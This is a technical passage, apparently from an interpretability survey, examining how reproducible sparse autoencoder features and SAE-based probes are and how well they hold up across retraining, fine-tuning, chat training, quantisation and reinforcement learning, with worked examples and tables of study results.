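A feature can classify well even if it doesn't reappear in other runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features from the 5-million-token run matched the largest run by Paulo and Belrose's rule, compared with 29% from the 50-million-token run.

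Even so, the best single feature from a small run usually classified texts about as well as the best one from the largest run, though the gap varied between SAEs. With one ReLU SAE, accuracy was 75.6% after 5 million tokens and 80.5% after 500 million. With a sparser one, it was 79.1% and 80.8%.

This experiment changed the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. The classification tests also used new texts from the same source as the training data. Two features can classify such texts alike but make different errors on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, the ten linear probes of Heindrich and colleagues had similar directions but very different accuracy outside SQuAD.

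A probe that uses several features should be more reproducible than one that uses a single feature, if different runs really do find the same space. Suppose a concept lies along the first of three dimensions. One SAE learns the three axes as its features, and another learns these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

The highest cosine between any feature in the first SAE and any in the second is 2/3, so by the 0.7 rule they share nothing. In the first SAE, one feature reads the concept exactly. In the second, the best single feature captures only two-thirds of it, but a probe can combine all three feature values:

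concept = (2f₁ − f₂ + 2f₃)/3

If the activations vary equally in all three dimensions and the two classes are two standard deviations apart along the first dimension, the first SAE's feature has an AUROC of 0.92. The second SAE's best feature has an AUROC of 0.83, and its three features combined also reach 0.92.

The example leaves out the encoder's activation function, which sets many values to zero and can discard part of the shared space. A k-sparse probe may also miss some of the features it needs. None of these studies trained multi-feature probes on SAEs with different seeds, so the reproducibility of such probes is only inferred from the geometry.

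Pooling several runs may also help. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the combined dictionary. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. But the method requires training several SAEs first, which removes much of the appeal of using a ready-made one.

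### Using an old dictionary on an updated model

A developer can also keep using the same SAE after updating the model. Three measurements then show how well the SAE still works: how accurately it reconstructs the updated model's activations, whether the same features fire on the same text as before, and whether a probe on those features still detects its concept. The probe can fail even when the first two results are good.

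The small JumpReLU encoder from earlier turns the activation (2, 1) into the code (2, 1, 0). An SAE probe with weights (1, −1, 0) and bias −0.5 gives this code a score of 0.5. If a model update swaps the two numbers in every activation, the code becomes (1, 2, 0). The SAE still reconstructs the activation perfectly and the same two features are active, but the score falls to −1.5, so the probe gives the opposite answer.

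Conversely, an SAE may reconstruct the new activations poorly even though the few features a probe uses still respond to the right texts.

### From base models to fine-tuned ones

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested SAEs trained on two base models. The project applied them unchanged to a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code:

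| Measure | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, before and after | 0.68, 0.58 | 0.97, −10.27 |
| Extra prediction loss with rebuilt activations, before and after | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.51, 4.21 |
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Average correlation between a feature's old and new values | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Negative variance explained means that the SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than if it always output the average activation. On the new Gemma model, its squared error was about 11 times the variance. Yet about 10% of the features tested still had a correlation above 0.8. A probe built on those features might have kept working, although the researchers warn that this result could be noise.

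The two models don't give a fair comparison of coding with mathematics, because the Gemma version had first gone through chat training, while the Mistral version came directly from the base model. Kissane and colleagues had already found that Gemma-2b's SAEs fail on its chat model, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. Checking the cosine similarity between old and new activations, which requires no SAE, would have given a warning in this case.

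Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested the move from base to chat models more widely, on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on the base models and applied them to conversations. Switching from general text to conversations raised the share of variance left unexplained by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

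The active features changed much more than reconstruction did. The researchers looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens whose activations differed most between the two models. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active per token, the models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the old directions can still describe the new activations, but different ones fire on the same text. Overlap was presumably higher on the other tokens, which this test left out.

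Drift could matter a great deal for a detector of harmful requests. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 were the same in the base and chat models. A k-sparse probe would thus pick very different features on the base model than on the chat model.

The old probe might still work, because a feature can drop out of the top 64 and still separate the classes. The prompt format also changed, and the team read activations at the end of the chat template in the chat model but at a line break in the base model. Some of the difference may therefore come from the position rather than the fine-tuning.

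When an old SAE no longer fits, a developer can train it further on the new model, which Kissane and colleagues found takes fairly little compute. The developer can also train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for the activations of both versions, which Anthropic researchers use to compare models. Either way, the developer should retest every probe, because the features it relies on may have changed.

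### Quantised models

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how rounding a model's weights changes the features of a frozen SAE. Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded models, then calculated the correlation between each feature's values in the two. A correlation above 0.9 counts as survival, one from 0.5 to 0.9 as degradation, and anything lower as damage. The results for Gemma-2-2B, with the change in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), were:

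| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

The 7-bit model predicted text slightly better than the original, although nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. When perplexity was measured a second way, the 6-bit model also did better than the original. A developer who checks only the model's predictions could therefore miss the degraded features.

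Degraded features may still work well in a detector. As a rough guide, if rounding only adds random noise, and a feature's new values have a correlation of r with its old ones within each class, the distance between the class means, in standard deviations, shrinks to r times its old value. A feature with an AUROC of 0.98 would fall to 0.97 at r = 0.9 and to 0.85 at r = 0.5. Many degraded features would therefore lose little AUROC, which is consistent with the very small changes in AUROC for frozen linear probes on quantised models.

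Features that never fire strongly were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of Gemma features with the highest peak values survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. Duan excluded any feature that fired on fewer than one token in a thousand, so the percentages leave out features for rare concepts, which a safety detector may need. The rounding method was the simplest available, and more careful methods might preserve more features.

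### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at tasks, seemed to change the features much less in one test. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and code, and ran the same solutions through the model before and after training. Of the 1,000 features that fired most often before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards.

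The SAE also rebuilt activations fairly well. On mathematics, the average cosine between original and rebuilt activations fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, and the drop on code was smaller. But a small change in cosine can mean a larger change in error. If the rebuilt activation has the best possible length, a cosine of c leaves 1 − c² of the original's squared length unexplained. By that formula, the unexplained share on mathematics rose from 8.4% to as much as 13.1%.

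The overlap figure covers only the 1,000 features that fire most often, about 1.5% of the SAE's 65,536, and many of these probably respond to ordinary words and symbols. It also measures how often features fire, not which tokens they fire on, so a feature could start firing on completely different tokens and remain in the top 1,000. Zhao and colleagues used the same SAE to decide which tokens the training should reward, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning that doesn't use an SAE in this way. Their training also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, which may have helped keep the features the same.

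### The missing comparison with linear probes

None of these update studies measured how accurately a frozen SAE probe detects a concept or compared frozen SAE probes with frozen linear probes on the same updates. Their results on reconstruction and active features cannot show which type of probe would stay accurate longer.

An SAE's activation function could make probes on its features more fragile. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5, and its values before thresholding are 0.6 to 1.0 on positive texts and 0 to 0.3 on negative ones. If an update lowers every value by 0.6, the feature is zero on all texts and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. A linear probe with the same direction would still rank the texts perfectly, so resetting its threshold would repair it. With TopK, a feature can also be set to zero because other features have become stronger, even if its own value hasn't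 changed.

The same cut-off can also protect a probe by removing small changes on texts where a feature should be inactive. If a probe uses only 16 features, a developer can check each one on stored texts to see which have changed. This is harder with a linear probe, which has thousands of weights.

A fair test would freeze both kinds of probe on the same model, apply the same updates, and measure AUROC as well as recall and false alarms at the old threshold. It could also include realignment, which maps new activations back to the old ones. A single fitted matrix, applied before the SAE's encoder, might repair every probe that uses that SAE if the mapping is accurate enough to keep weak features on the correct side of their thresholds.
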